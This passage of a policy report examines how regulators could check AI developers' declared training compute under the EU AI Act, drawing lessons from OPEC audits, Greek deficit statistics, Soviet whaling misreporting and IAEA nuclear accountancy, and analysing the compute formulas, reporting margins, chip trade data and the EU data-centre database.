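OPEC+ decided in late 2025 to have outside consultants assess capacity. The plan assigned 19 of the 22 members to the American firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton, with authority to examine wells, reservoir management and drilling schedules. The alliance defined capacity in advance as the average daily output that a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. Russia, Iran and Venezuela refused an American auditor, so an Indian firm was to assess Russia and Venezuela. Iran's capacity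 was to be its average production from August to October 2026 as estimated by the secondary sources, the same panel that the audit was meant to improve on.

Iraq rejected the consultants' estimate that its capacity was below 5 million b/d, and its oil minister insisted on 5.2 million, Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* reports. Iraq had also told OPEC that it produced almost 4.9 million b/d in October, about 9% more than the secondary sources' figure of 4.491 million. It had been among the worst overproducers in 2024, but it was now reporting more than outsiders could find, as one would expect when a high figure helps in the negotiations.

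At its meeting on 29 November 2026, OPEC+ endorsed the assessments as a reference for the 2027 baselines. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* reports that the group also gave some countries until the end of March to continue discussions with the consultants, and postponed the decision on output until June 2027 at the latest. Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota* (2026) reports that a day later an Iraqi deputy prime minister said Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million b/d. That is more than the capacity Iraq's own oil minister had claimed. The auditors had better access than the panel did, but the countries they audited also decide what happens to the results.

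### Greek deficits and a statistical office without audit powers

EU countries are supposed to keep their annual government deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the official deficit figures but does not compile them from the governments' accounts. In its October 2009 release, Eurostat described its data as based on figures reported by member states. Greece's figures came from a national statistical service that was not independent of the finance ministry, and they became official EU figures when Eurostat published them.

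Eurostat had known for years that the Greek figures were unreliable. In 2004 it found misreporting on 11 issues. From then until 2009 it made ten visits to check Greek data and published reservations about the data five times. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) explains why these measures did not work. Eurostat could judge whether a figure was plausible and followed the accounting rules, but it had no power to audit the accounts behind it or to control what ministries and other bodies told the statisticians. The system relied on good faith, and the report notes that "Deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation."

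In April 2009 Eurostat validated a Greek deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008. Greece sent new figures on 2 October and replaced them on 21 October with a set that put the 2008 deficit at 7.7%. One of the changes between the two October versions, listed in a European Commission annex, was a correction of 722 million to the state budget balance. The new total came from Greece itself rather than from Eurostat's checks. EUobserver reports that a newly elected government had taken office there.

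The figure for 2009 moved further:

| Date | 2009 deficit (% of GDP) | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | Greek government's plan |
| 21 October 2009 | 12.5 | Revised Greek plan |
| Before April 2010 | 12.7 | Greek government's estimate |
| 22 April 2010 | 13.6 | Eurostat, with a reservation |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Eurostat, after further checks |

The last figure is more than four times the first, but false reporting accounts for only part of the difference. The Commission attributes the jump from 3.7% to 12.5% to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. The early figures were also forecasts, which Eurostat did not examine. The revision for 2008 is a fairer measure of the error, because that year was already over when Eurostat validated the original figure. The corrected 2008 deficit was about one and a half times as large.

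Eurostat also underestimated its own uncertainty, as the last two figures in the table show. ForexLive (2010) reported the 13.6% figure with Eurostat's warning that it might change by another 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points (a copy of Eurostat's release gives the same range). Seven months later the estimate had risen by 1.8 points, as City A.M.'s *Greece’s 2009 deficit is revised up for third time* reports. An overseer that has found some of the errors in a set of accounts can easily base its estimate of the remaining uncertainty on those errors alone and miss the others.

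The EU changed Eurostat's powers in July 2010. According to the European Commission (2011), the amended regulation allows Eurostat to make special visits in exceptional cases where it has clearly identified significant risks or problems with the data, and to examine the sources from which national statisticians derive their figures. Routine visits were also to become more frequent. In October 2010, Eurostat (2010) left Greece's figures out of its regular release, pending its own checks and the Greek Court of Auditors' annual report. By the time Eurostat validated the 2009 data in November, a new independent Greek authority was compiling the country's figures, according to the Eurogroup (2010) of euro area finance ministers.

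Under the new power, Eurostat can make a special visit only when there is evidence of a serious problem, a limitation that would matter in any field. Greece's repeated revisions had provided plenty of evidence, but a government that kept its false figures consistent from year to year would give Eurostat less reason to visit.

### Soviet whaling and two sets of books

The International Whaling Commission, founded under a 1946 treaty, limited how many whales its members could catch and protected some species completely. Each country counted its own catch and sent the figures to a bureau in Norway, which compiled the international statistics. Inspectors sailed on the factory ships that processed the whales, but for decades they came from the ship's own country. Scientists used the catch statistics to estimate how many whales were left, so a false report distorted both the record of a fleet's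 compliance and the estimate of how much whaling the population could sustain.

Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed Soviet whaling from 1948 onwards. The fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left about 179,000 of them out of their reports, so the true total was about one and a half times the declared one. The gap was far larger for particular species. The Soviet Union reported 2,710 humpback whales from the southern hemisphere but killed more than 48,000, roughly 18 times as many. In the North Pacific, it over-reported catches of some legal species to hide illegal catches of others. Comparing only total catches would have missed much of this misreporting.

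Around 25,000 of the humpbacks died in two Antarctic seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand, which depended on the same populations, ran out of humpbacks and closed soon afterwards. Scientists saw that the population had collapsed, and the reported catches were far too small to explain it. This mismatch was independent physical evidence that something was wrong, but it did not show who had killed the whales or how many kills had gone unreported.

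Accurate figures survived because the Soviet ministry needed them to run whaling as part of the planned economy, which set production targets and paid bonuses to crews that exceeded them. The fleets therefore kept accurate secret reports as well as the false ones sent abroad. Alexey Yablokov, an environmental adviser to President Yeltsin, disclosed the deception in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and more than forty years after the first false returns. Biologists who had sailed with the fleets had kept copies of the original data, and Ivashchenko and her colleagues later found further industry reports in Russian archives.

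A more ordinary measure, placing observers from other nations on whaling ships, had already done much to reduce the cheating. The whaling countries began doing this in 1972, after discussing it for many years and repeatedly failing to agree.

Once accurate Soviet records were available, Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the Catch?*, used them to test Japanese whaling figures. They compared the lengths of female sperm whales in the Soviet records with those that Japanese fleets had reported from the North Pacific in the same period. Well under a tenth of the females in the Soviet records reached the legal minimum length that then applied, but the Japanese fleets reported that almost all of theirs did, an implausibly high share. An overseer can similarly test declarations that cluster just below a threshold, but only if it knows how honest declarations would be distributed. In the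 whaling case, learning the honest distribution required one set of reliable records.

### Material accountancy

Inspectors of nuclear material can do something that was impossible for the whaling statisticians: they can measure what is left. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, treats a plant rather like a warehouse. For a given period it calculates

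material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. Its books should show 120 kg at the end. If the inspectors measure 117 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for, which could be due to theft or measurement error. If each of the four quantities has an independent error of 0.5%, the errors combine to a standard deviation of about 3.5 kg, so a 3 kg shortfall is unremarkable.

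With the same tolerances as in the earlier model of a compute check, an inspector who accepts false alarms in 5% of the years when nothing is stolen must ignore any shortfall below about 5.8 kg. A theft would have to be about 11.7 kg for the inspector to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, so even in this small plant the material balance might not reveal a diversion of that size.

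The problem grows with the size of the plant, because the error is roughly proportional to the amount of plutonium processed. For a large plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, an overall error of 1% is a standard deviation of 80 kg. On the same assumptions, a diversion would have to reach about 263 kg, or nearly 33 significant quantities, to be caught 95% of the time. Inspectors therefore supplement the material balance with cameras, seals and samples.

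The balance also depends on an opening stock, which the country itself declares when it first comes under inspection. Any plutonium that it separated earlier and left out of the declaration never enters the account, so the account can be consistent even if the country has an undeclared store elsewhere.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, submitted that May, the country said it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990, from damaged fuel rods of its reactor at Yongbyon.

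The inspectors checked this history by wiping surfaces in the plant, taking samples of the plutonium and the waste, and having laboratories analyse them. One of the methods estimates when plutonium was last chemically separated. Plutonium from a reactor contains the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. After one year the amount of americium-241 is about 5% of the remaining plutonium-241, after two years about 10% and after three about 16%. If all the plutonium came from one campaign in 1990, every sample should give the same date. The samples indicated several campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

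According to the IAEA's fact sheet on the case, there was also a mismatch between the declared plutonium, the waste solutions and the agency's own analysis, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared.

This check worked because radioactive decay fixed the reference figure, which North Korea could not influence. The operators could have prepared a consistent story only if they had known how much the laboratories could learn from traces on a surface. They had to submit their declaration before the inspectors took the samples, so they could not adjust it to the results.

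The analysis proved that the declared history was false, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and the amount is still uncertain. American intelligence agencies estimated that there might be enough for one or two weapons. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from selecting the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The IAEA had detected the false declaration in less than a year, but it could not make North Korea correct it.

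### What carries over to compute

Researchers who study possible agreements on AI often use nuclear inspection as a model. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with the right preparations, verifying rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips need not be harder than problems nuclear arms control has already managed. This depends heavily on developing affordable ways to inspect the hardware without exposing its owners' secrets. Governments would also have to set up an initial, incomplete system early, with enough authority to close its gaps quickly when they want to. The IAEA was able to sample in North Korea because it had already agreed the right to do so and had the laboratories to analyse the samples.

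The AI Office's legal powers fall somewhere between those of Eurostat before 2010 and those of the IAEA. It can fine a company for false answers, which Eurostat could not do to Greece, but it has no explicit power equivalent to the IAEA's practice of wiping walls to collect samples.

The physical comparison is weaker because plutonium persists after production and computing operations do not. An inspector who missed some plutonium one year can weigh it the next. The trained model remains, but it contains no equivalent of americium that would show how many operations went into it, and developers can reach similar models with quite different amounts of compute. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could retrieve later. Without such evidence, an overseer can still compare a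 cluster's capacity with its verified uses, an approach known as compute accounting, but cannot correct an error by taking another inventory.

Large computing clusters do share the problem of large plutonium plants. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Even an optimistic 1% error in its annual account is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold. On the assumptions used for the plutonium plant, an overseer could reliably detect undeclared training from the account only if it used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP or more. The largest developers therefore have the most room to hide a training run within the error.

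Oil is a closer parallel than plutonium in this respect, because chips and electricity leave traces. An overseer can count the chips in a building, as it can count tankers in a port, and a grid operator's meter records how much electricity the building used. But that total includes cooling, failed experiments and computing for customers, much as a tanker may carry condensate along with crude. To estimate the electricity used by one training run, the overseer has to subtract these other uses, and the developer is usually the one who knows how large they are.

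The whaling records suggest that overseers could also check the bills a company receives for rented computing capacity, or its records of how it divides its own clusters among competing teams. People inside and outside the company depend on these figures for their money and working time, so they have reasons to keep them accurate even if the company reports a different total to the overseer.

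## How a developer calculates the figure it declares

Developers calculate their training compute either from the machines they used or from the model they built. Erben and colleagues stress that both calculations are approximations. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a formula for each approach. Providers may use either formula or another method, but they should document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

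### The two formulas

The hardware-based approach multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds they were in use, H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

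One of the annex's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on NVIDIA's widely used H100 chip. That figure is already the product of N and L. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture-based approach counts the operations that the model's design requires. Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a dense transformer every parameter takes part in processing every token. For large models of this kind, the annex gives the approximation

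C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (in the earlier model of a check, D was the declared figure). In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, needs about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token.

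Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. They send each token through only some of their parts, so Erben and colleagues would count only the active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, a developer that enters the larger number overstates its compute tenfold.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model for outsiders to try both formulas. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports.

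The hardware-based result starts from the 30.84 million hours of H100 time listed in Meta's model card, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the configuration, so the result is 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% to 25% more than the architecture-based result.

Part of the gap arises because the 6 × P × D shortcut leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to others in the same text. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the share that attention adds to the main operations as s/(6h), where s is the number of tokens in each training text and h is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Llama has a width of 16,384, and Meta used texts of 8,192 tokens for most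 of the training, so attention adds about 8%. NVIDIA's guide to benchmarking the model gives a count of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per text of that length, which comes to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for all 15.6 trillion tokens.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the hours. Meta's utilisation figures describe particular configurations while running, but the 30.84 million hours may include restarts and other less productive time. An average utilisation of about 35% would reconcile the hours with 3.8 × 10^25.

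| Method | Llama 3.1 405B (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × P × D | 3.8 |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 |
| NVIDIA's count per text, applied to all tokens | 4.1 |
| Hardware-based, 38% utilisation | 4.2 |
| Hardware-based, 43% utilisation | 4.7 |
| Hardware-based, 50% utilisation, as in the annex's example | 5.5 |

Every figure is far above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of method doesn't affect Llama's classification, but it could affect a smaller model's. If the two methods differed by 19%, as they do for Llama at 41% utilisation, a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP by the first method would have 1.07 × 10^25 by the second, and the provider could declare a figure below the threshold by choosing the first.

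A footnote in the guidelines is meant to define when the shortcut is accurate enough for providers to use, but it seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Llama's parameter count is about 37 million times that threshold, even for the texts of 131,072 tokens that Meta used late in training. At that length, however, attention adds 133% to the shortcut's total, according to the formula above. The drafters probably meant to compare the length of the text with the model's width. The mistake matters little for Llama, because Erben and colleagues estimate that about 5% of its training used such long texts, but it could matter for a developer that trains mainly on long documents.

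### Peak speed and utilisation

A chip's theoretical peak depends on the number format. NVIDIA gives 989 trillion FLOP per second for the H100 in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that trains in FP8 has to use the higher peak in its calculation.

When half of the parameters in each small group are zero, a pattern called sparsity, NVIDIA's chips can also skip the corresponding operations. A peak that includes the skipped operations is twice the dense peak. Some sources give a BF16 figure of about 1,978 trillion for the H100, almost exactly double NVIDIA's 989 trillion, which suggests that the higher figure includes skipped operations. An ordinary dense run cannot reach that higher figure. The annex uses the dense peak in its H100 example, but its definition of H does not distinguish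 between the two peaks.

A developer that uses the wrong peak still gets the right total if it measures utilisation against that same peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a run in which each H100 achieved 558 trillion FLOP per second. That is 56% of the dense peak, 28% of the sparse peak, or 70% of 794.5 trillion, the highest speed the chip is thought to reach in practice. Multiplying each percentage by its own peak gives the same speed. But if a developer multiplies 28% by the dense peak, it halves its total, so a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP appears as 0.75 × 10^25. Both inputs would look reasonable to someone checking them separately.

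A chip can sometimes exceed its advertised peak speed. *LLMQ* (2025) tested large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, on several cheaper chips. NVIDIA's L40S reached about three quarters of its advertised peak, while the 5060 Ti reached up to 108%.

Utilisation is even less certain, because it varies during a run and developers measure it in different ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training once the run had settled, but 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. A developer that applied 21% to the slow periods as well would overstate its compute by about a sixth.

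In *Thomson* (2026), a developer applied the annex's hardware formula to each stage of training. For its large model, it used utilisation values measured while training a smaller one and obtained 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the result of assuming 30% throughout. The value for one stage was 85%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, so the 85% may measure something else, such as how busy the chips were. The uncertainty didn't affect the developer's legal position, because even at 100% utilisation the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A small developer can use this argument without measuring utilisation, but it doesn't work for one near the threshold.

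### What the total includes

Even with perfect measurements, a developer has to know which operations to count. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. According to the annex, which gives examples, the list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
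| Generating synthetic (model-written) training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights are merged into this one or used as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during training, and other auxiliary models | No |
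| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

These rules can determine whether an honestly calculated figure exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens of human text and 1 trillion synthetic tokens. The 6 × P × D formula gives 0.84 × 10^25 FLOP for this training. To obtain the synthetic text, the developer had a model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Writing a token requires only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so this adds 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold, if the synthetic data remain private. If the data are publicly accessible, the developer can leave out the compute used to generate them and declare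 0.84 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

Developers may also lack the information the rule requires. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4 itself. A developer that buys text from another company's closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters that model has, so it has to guess how much compute each token took.

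Excluding distillation parents can lower the figure much further. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which preserved 97% of its parent's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the parent. Under the guidelines, a provider that distils a model need not count the parent's training, however large it was. The annex does not mention the compute used to run the parent to produce the outputs that the smaller model learns from, but the general rule suggests that providers should count it.

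Experts who advise the Commission would count some of this compute differently. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, whether or not the data are public, although they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total. If a developer combines ten models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, the total under the guidelines is at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, unless developers began to exploit this. An overseer that compares a declaration with an outside estimate therefore has to check that both follow the same rules. Epoch AI's estimates, for instance, exclude synthetic data generation.

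### Recomputed activations

During the forward pass, chips store intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. If memory is short, they can discard the activations and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them amounts to another forward pass, which raises the count by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Selective recomputation, which *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* describes, repeats only part of the attention step. For a model of Llama's width and texts of 8,192 tokens, it would add about 3%. Meta used no recomputation when it trained on texts of that length.

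Suppose, as in the earlier example of bias, that an operator reports 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeat operations. This is a fairly extreme case, since repeating the whole forward pass once would bring the total to only 1.33 × 10^25. Under the EU rules the operator's report is correct, and since the reported total does not exceed 10^25, the model is not presumed to have systemic risk.

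The architecture-based formula leaves out recomputation automatically. The result of the hardware-based formula depends on how utilisation is defined. Suppose the chips in this example could have performed 3 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. They ran at 50% of that speed, but only 33% of the peak went into operations that the model itself required. The second percentage is called model FLOPs utilisation, which Meta and the *Beam Model Technical Report* use. The annex refers only to the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", so a developer has to infer from the exclusion of recomputation that it should use the lower percentage.

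### The 30% margin

Under the guidelines, a provider may report an estimate if, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported amount. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training has finished.

Because the margin is a percentage of the reported amount, a declaration of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP is compatible with a true total of up to 1.3 × 0.8 × 10^25 = 1.04 × 10^25. The true total could be over the threshold for any declaration above 10^25 / 1.3, or about 0.77 × 10^25, and it could be at or below the threshold for declarations up to about 1.43 × 10^25. Between these two values, even an honest declaration does not establish which side of the threshold the model is on. An overseer could respond with a guard band, a margin below the legal limit within which it looks more closely.

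The margin is meant to cover uncertainty, and nothing in the guidelines suggests that a provider may deduct 30% from a total it knows. The margin also does not change the threshold in the Act, which is 10^25. But the guidelines refer to the provider's own judgement and let it choose its method. If one reasonable method gives 0.8 × 10^25 and another gives 1.04 × 10^25, a provider that reports the lower result can argue that it followed the guidelines. The Commission would have to show that the provider did not believe its own estimate, or that the true total was outside the margin.

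The margin also limits what an overseer could prove with a perfect reference figure. A developer that honestly declares 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP may have used up to 1.235 × 10^25 FLOP. A discrepancy within that margin proves that the declared figure is wrong, but not that the developer breached the guidelines on estimation.

Estimates made in good faith by different methods can easily differ by more than the margin. For 23 models with enough published information, Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and architecture-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the higher estimate is correct and a provider reported the lower one, the true figure is about 40% above its report, which is outside the margin. If the lower estimate is correct and the provider reported the higher one, the true figure is only about 29% below its report, which is within the margin.

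Erben and colleagues would therefore require both estimates and average them. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product) in their main text, but the harmonic mean, which gives a lower result, in their annex. For estimates of 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, so the model would be above the threshold only if the geometric mean were used.

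### Comparing the developer's two estimates

The overseer can also check the two estimates against each other, which Erben and colleagues call concordance. They set the threshold at the tenfold gap mentioned earlier and note that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. The overseer could ask for the inputs to both formulas as well.

A tenfold gap could mean that a developer counted all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones. A smaller gap might mean that it left a stage of training out of the architecture-based estimate, since the hardware-based estimate normally includes everything that ran on the chips. But to find most such omissions, the overseer would have to investigate gaps well below tenfold, and many of those gaps would have innocent explanations.

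The test would not detect fraud, as Erben and colleagues concede, and a developer may need to change only two inputs to pass it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens, using 16,384 H100s for 27 days at 40% utilisation. Both formulas give about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then claims to have used 7.9 trillion tokens at 25% utilisation. Both formulas now give about 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, although the stated chip count, duration, peak speed and parameter count are all true. A utilisation of 25% is within the normal range and higher than the 21% in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

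Even if the developer lowered the token count but forgot to change the utilisation figure, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 1.6, which is within the range of honest disagreement.

The two estimates may also agree because one is calculated from the other. To obtain model FLOPs utilisation, a developer divides the operations that the model required by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calculates the required operations as six times the number of active parameters for each token. For a dense model, utilisation over a whole run is then

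U = (6 × P × D) / (N × L × H)

When the developer puts this utilisation value into the hardware-based formula, N, L and H cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D. A false token count therefore changes both estimates by the same proportion, and they still agree exactly. This common-source error follows from the usual definition of utilisation. The Llama comparison partly avoided it only because the utilisation figures and the total hours came from separate disclosures and did not cover quite the same period.

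An overseer could ask for a utilisation figure calculated from the chips' activity records, not from the token count. The two estimates would then rest on different measurements, which would make an honest developer's mistakes easier to find. A dishonest developer would have to alter the activity records as well, which takes more work and may involve more employees. Erben and colleagues also want providers to keep a formula for each training phase and statistics on the length of the training texts. An overseer could use these records to repeat the whole calculation, but the developer would still supply every input.

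## How accurate the available reference figures are

To check a declaration without the developer's inputs, an overseer has to start from something visible outside the company, such as chip shipments, buildings, electricity use or a published model. Converting any of these into FLOP requires assumptions, and some of the figures still come from the developer.

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a training run at the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for that long. If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the run draws about 4 MW and uses nearly 10 GWh of electricity. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as many chips, and ten times the power and electricity, to finish in the same time.

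### Chip exports and smuggled chips

Customs authorities record what shippers declare, typically a tariff code, a value, a quantity or weight, and a country of destination. Tariff codes are broad, so a server with eight AI chips can share a code with an ordinary office server. To estimate computing capacity from trade data, an analyst has to guess which part of the trade is AI servers and divide the value of that part by a price.

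Suppose a country imports AI servers worth 1 billion dollars, and the price per chip, including its share of the server, is between 30,000 and 50,000 dollars. The country has then received between 20,000 and 33,000 chips. If they are all H100s and run a single training job for 100 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, they perform between 0.5 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. This range includes the 10^26 threshold, and it does not yet account for uncertainty about who owns the chips.

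The customs figures come from exporters and importers, and so usually not from the developer. Their main weakness is that they don't cover what happens to the chips after the importer receives them. A distributor may sell the chips to twenty customers or rent them to a developer in another country, and neither transaction appears in the data.

Smuggling also makes the recorded destination wrong. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Official Chinese import figures would not include these chips, and a transit country's statistics might record them as ordinary purchases. If they were all H100s in one cluster, 10,000 chips could perform 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and 140,000 could perform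 4.8 × 10^26. Smuggled chips are probably spread over many buyers, but even 10,000 in one cluster would be enough for a run above the EU threshold, so low official import figures cannot rule one out.

Even a perfect count of a country's chips would reveal little about how much compute a single training run used. To forecast how many models will exceed the legal thresholds, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, had to estimate how total AI compute is divided among individual models. They assumed that 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models that developers release, and the rest into answering users' queries, experiments and other work. In the historical data, the year's largest model used 46% of training compute in 2020 and 15% in 2022. For their forecasts, they allowed any share from 5% to 50%.

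On these assumptions, if a country's chips performed 10^27 FLOP in a year, 4 × 10^26 FLOP went into released models, and the largest of those models took between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for the largest model therefore spans a factor of ten even when the total is exact.

The total is uncertain too. Kumar and Manning estimated that AI computation grows 6.3-fold a year based on past training runs, and 3.4-fold based on chip stocks and their use. After two years, the faster rate gives 3.4 times as much computation as the slower one. They settled on 4.1-fold by giving the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, a weighting they call subjective.

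### The EU's data-centre database

The EU has an official database of data centres where training could take place. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report to it if a data centre's IT equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kW. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), reports are due by 15 May each year and generally cover the previous calendar year. The electricity for a run that ended in January 2026 would therefore be included in an annual total due in May 2027, whereas the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold.

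The consultancy EY and two research partners examined the first round of reports in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). They had usable data from 770 data centres, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. Six member states contributed nothing usable, and five more had fewer than three reporting sites each. Coverage elsewhere varied widely:

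| Country | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |

The 35% reporting rate is rough because the estimate of 2,199 data centres relies heavily on a commercial directory in which operators list themselves voluntarily, and no member state could say how many data centres it had. The consultants also could not tell how many of the missing sites were above 500 kW and so had a duty to report. Of the 770 that reported, 608 were above that size. Some operators missed the deadline or had trouble with the new system. Others, which rent space to many customers, said they lacked the data or could not disclose it. The Green Web Foundation, which keeps its own data set on the sustainability of technology companies,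 put participation at about 36% and knew of no consequences for operators that failed to report.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 days needs about 4 MW, so it would fit into many of the sites in the database's two largest size classes, which contain 217 sites of 2 to 10 MW and 55 above 10 MW. An overseer could use these entries as a first list of places to ask about, but the entries do not show which sites contain AI chips. Operators report an indicator of their servers' capacity, but the consultants suspect that it is too vague and misses servers built around AI chips.

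Some of the reported numbers are also unreliable. The consultants judged 76.8% of the participating data centres reliable. The worst results were for full-load hours, the number of hours a site would have to run at full power to use the electricity it reported. Only 68.7% of sites passed on this measure, which would help an overseer tell a busy training site from an idle one. Many had fewer than 50 hours or more than 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

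The average site in the study reported 17,075 kW of installed IT power and 15.5 million kWh of IT consumption, which would mean about 905 full-load hours. The medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect, give about 4,180 hours. The most likely explanation for the gap is that some operators entered their installed power in the wrong unit. An overseer that used the average power to estimate computing capacity would get a figure several times too high.

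None of these tests would detect a false report whose figures are consistent and plausible, because they only compare an operator's figures with one another or with a plausible range. One test is also very weak, since it only requires a site's installed power in kilowatts to be no larger than its annual consumption in kilowatt-hours. A data centre would pass if it ran at full power for one hour in the year, yet 2.8% of the sites failed. A developer with its own data centre could report two thirds of its true electricity use, both in total and for the IT equipment, and would probably pass all the tests.

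Outsiders cannot look for such cases because the entries for individual sites are secret. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope got this secrecy rule into the 2024 legislation. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* adds that the final wording differs by only a couple of words from what the industry had asked for, and that the rule also blocks freedom of information requests. The public sees only European Commission reports and a dashboard of aggregated data.

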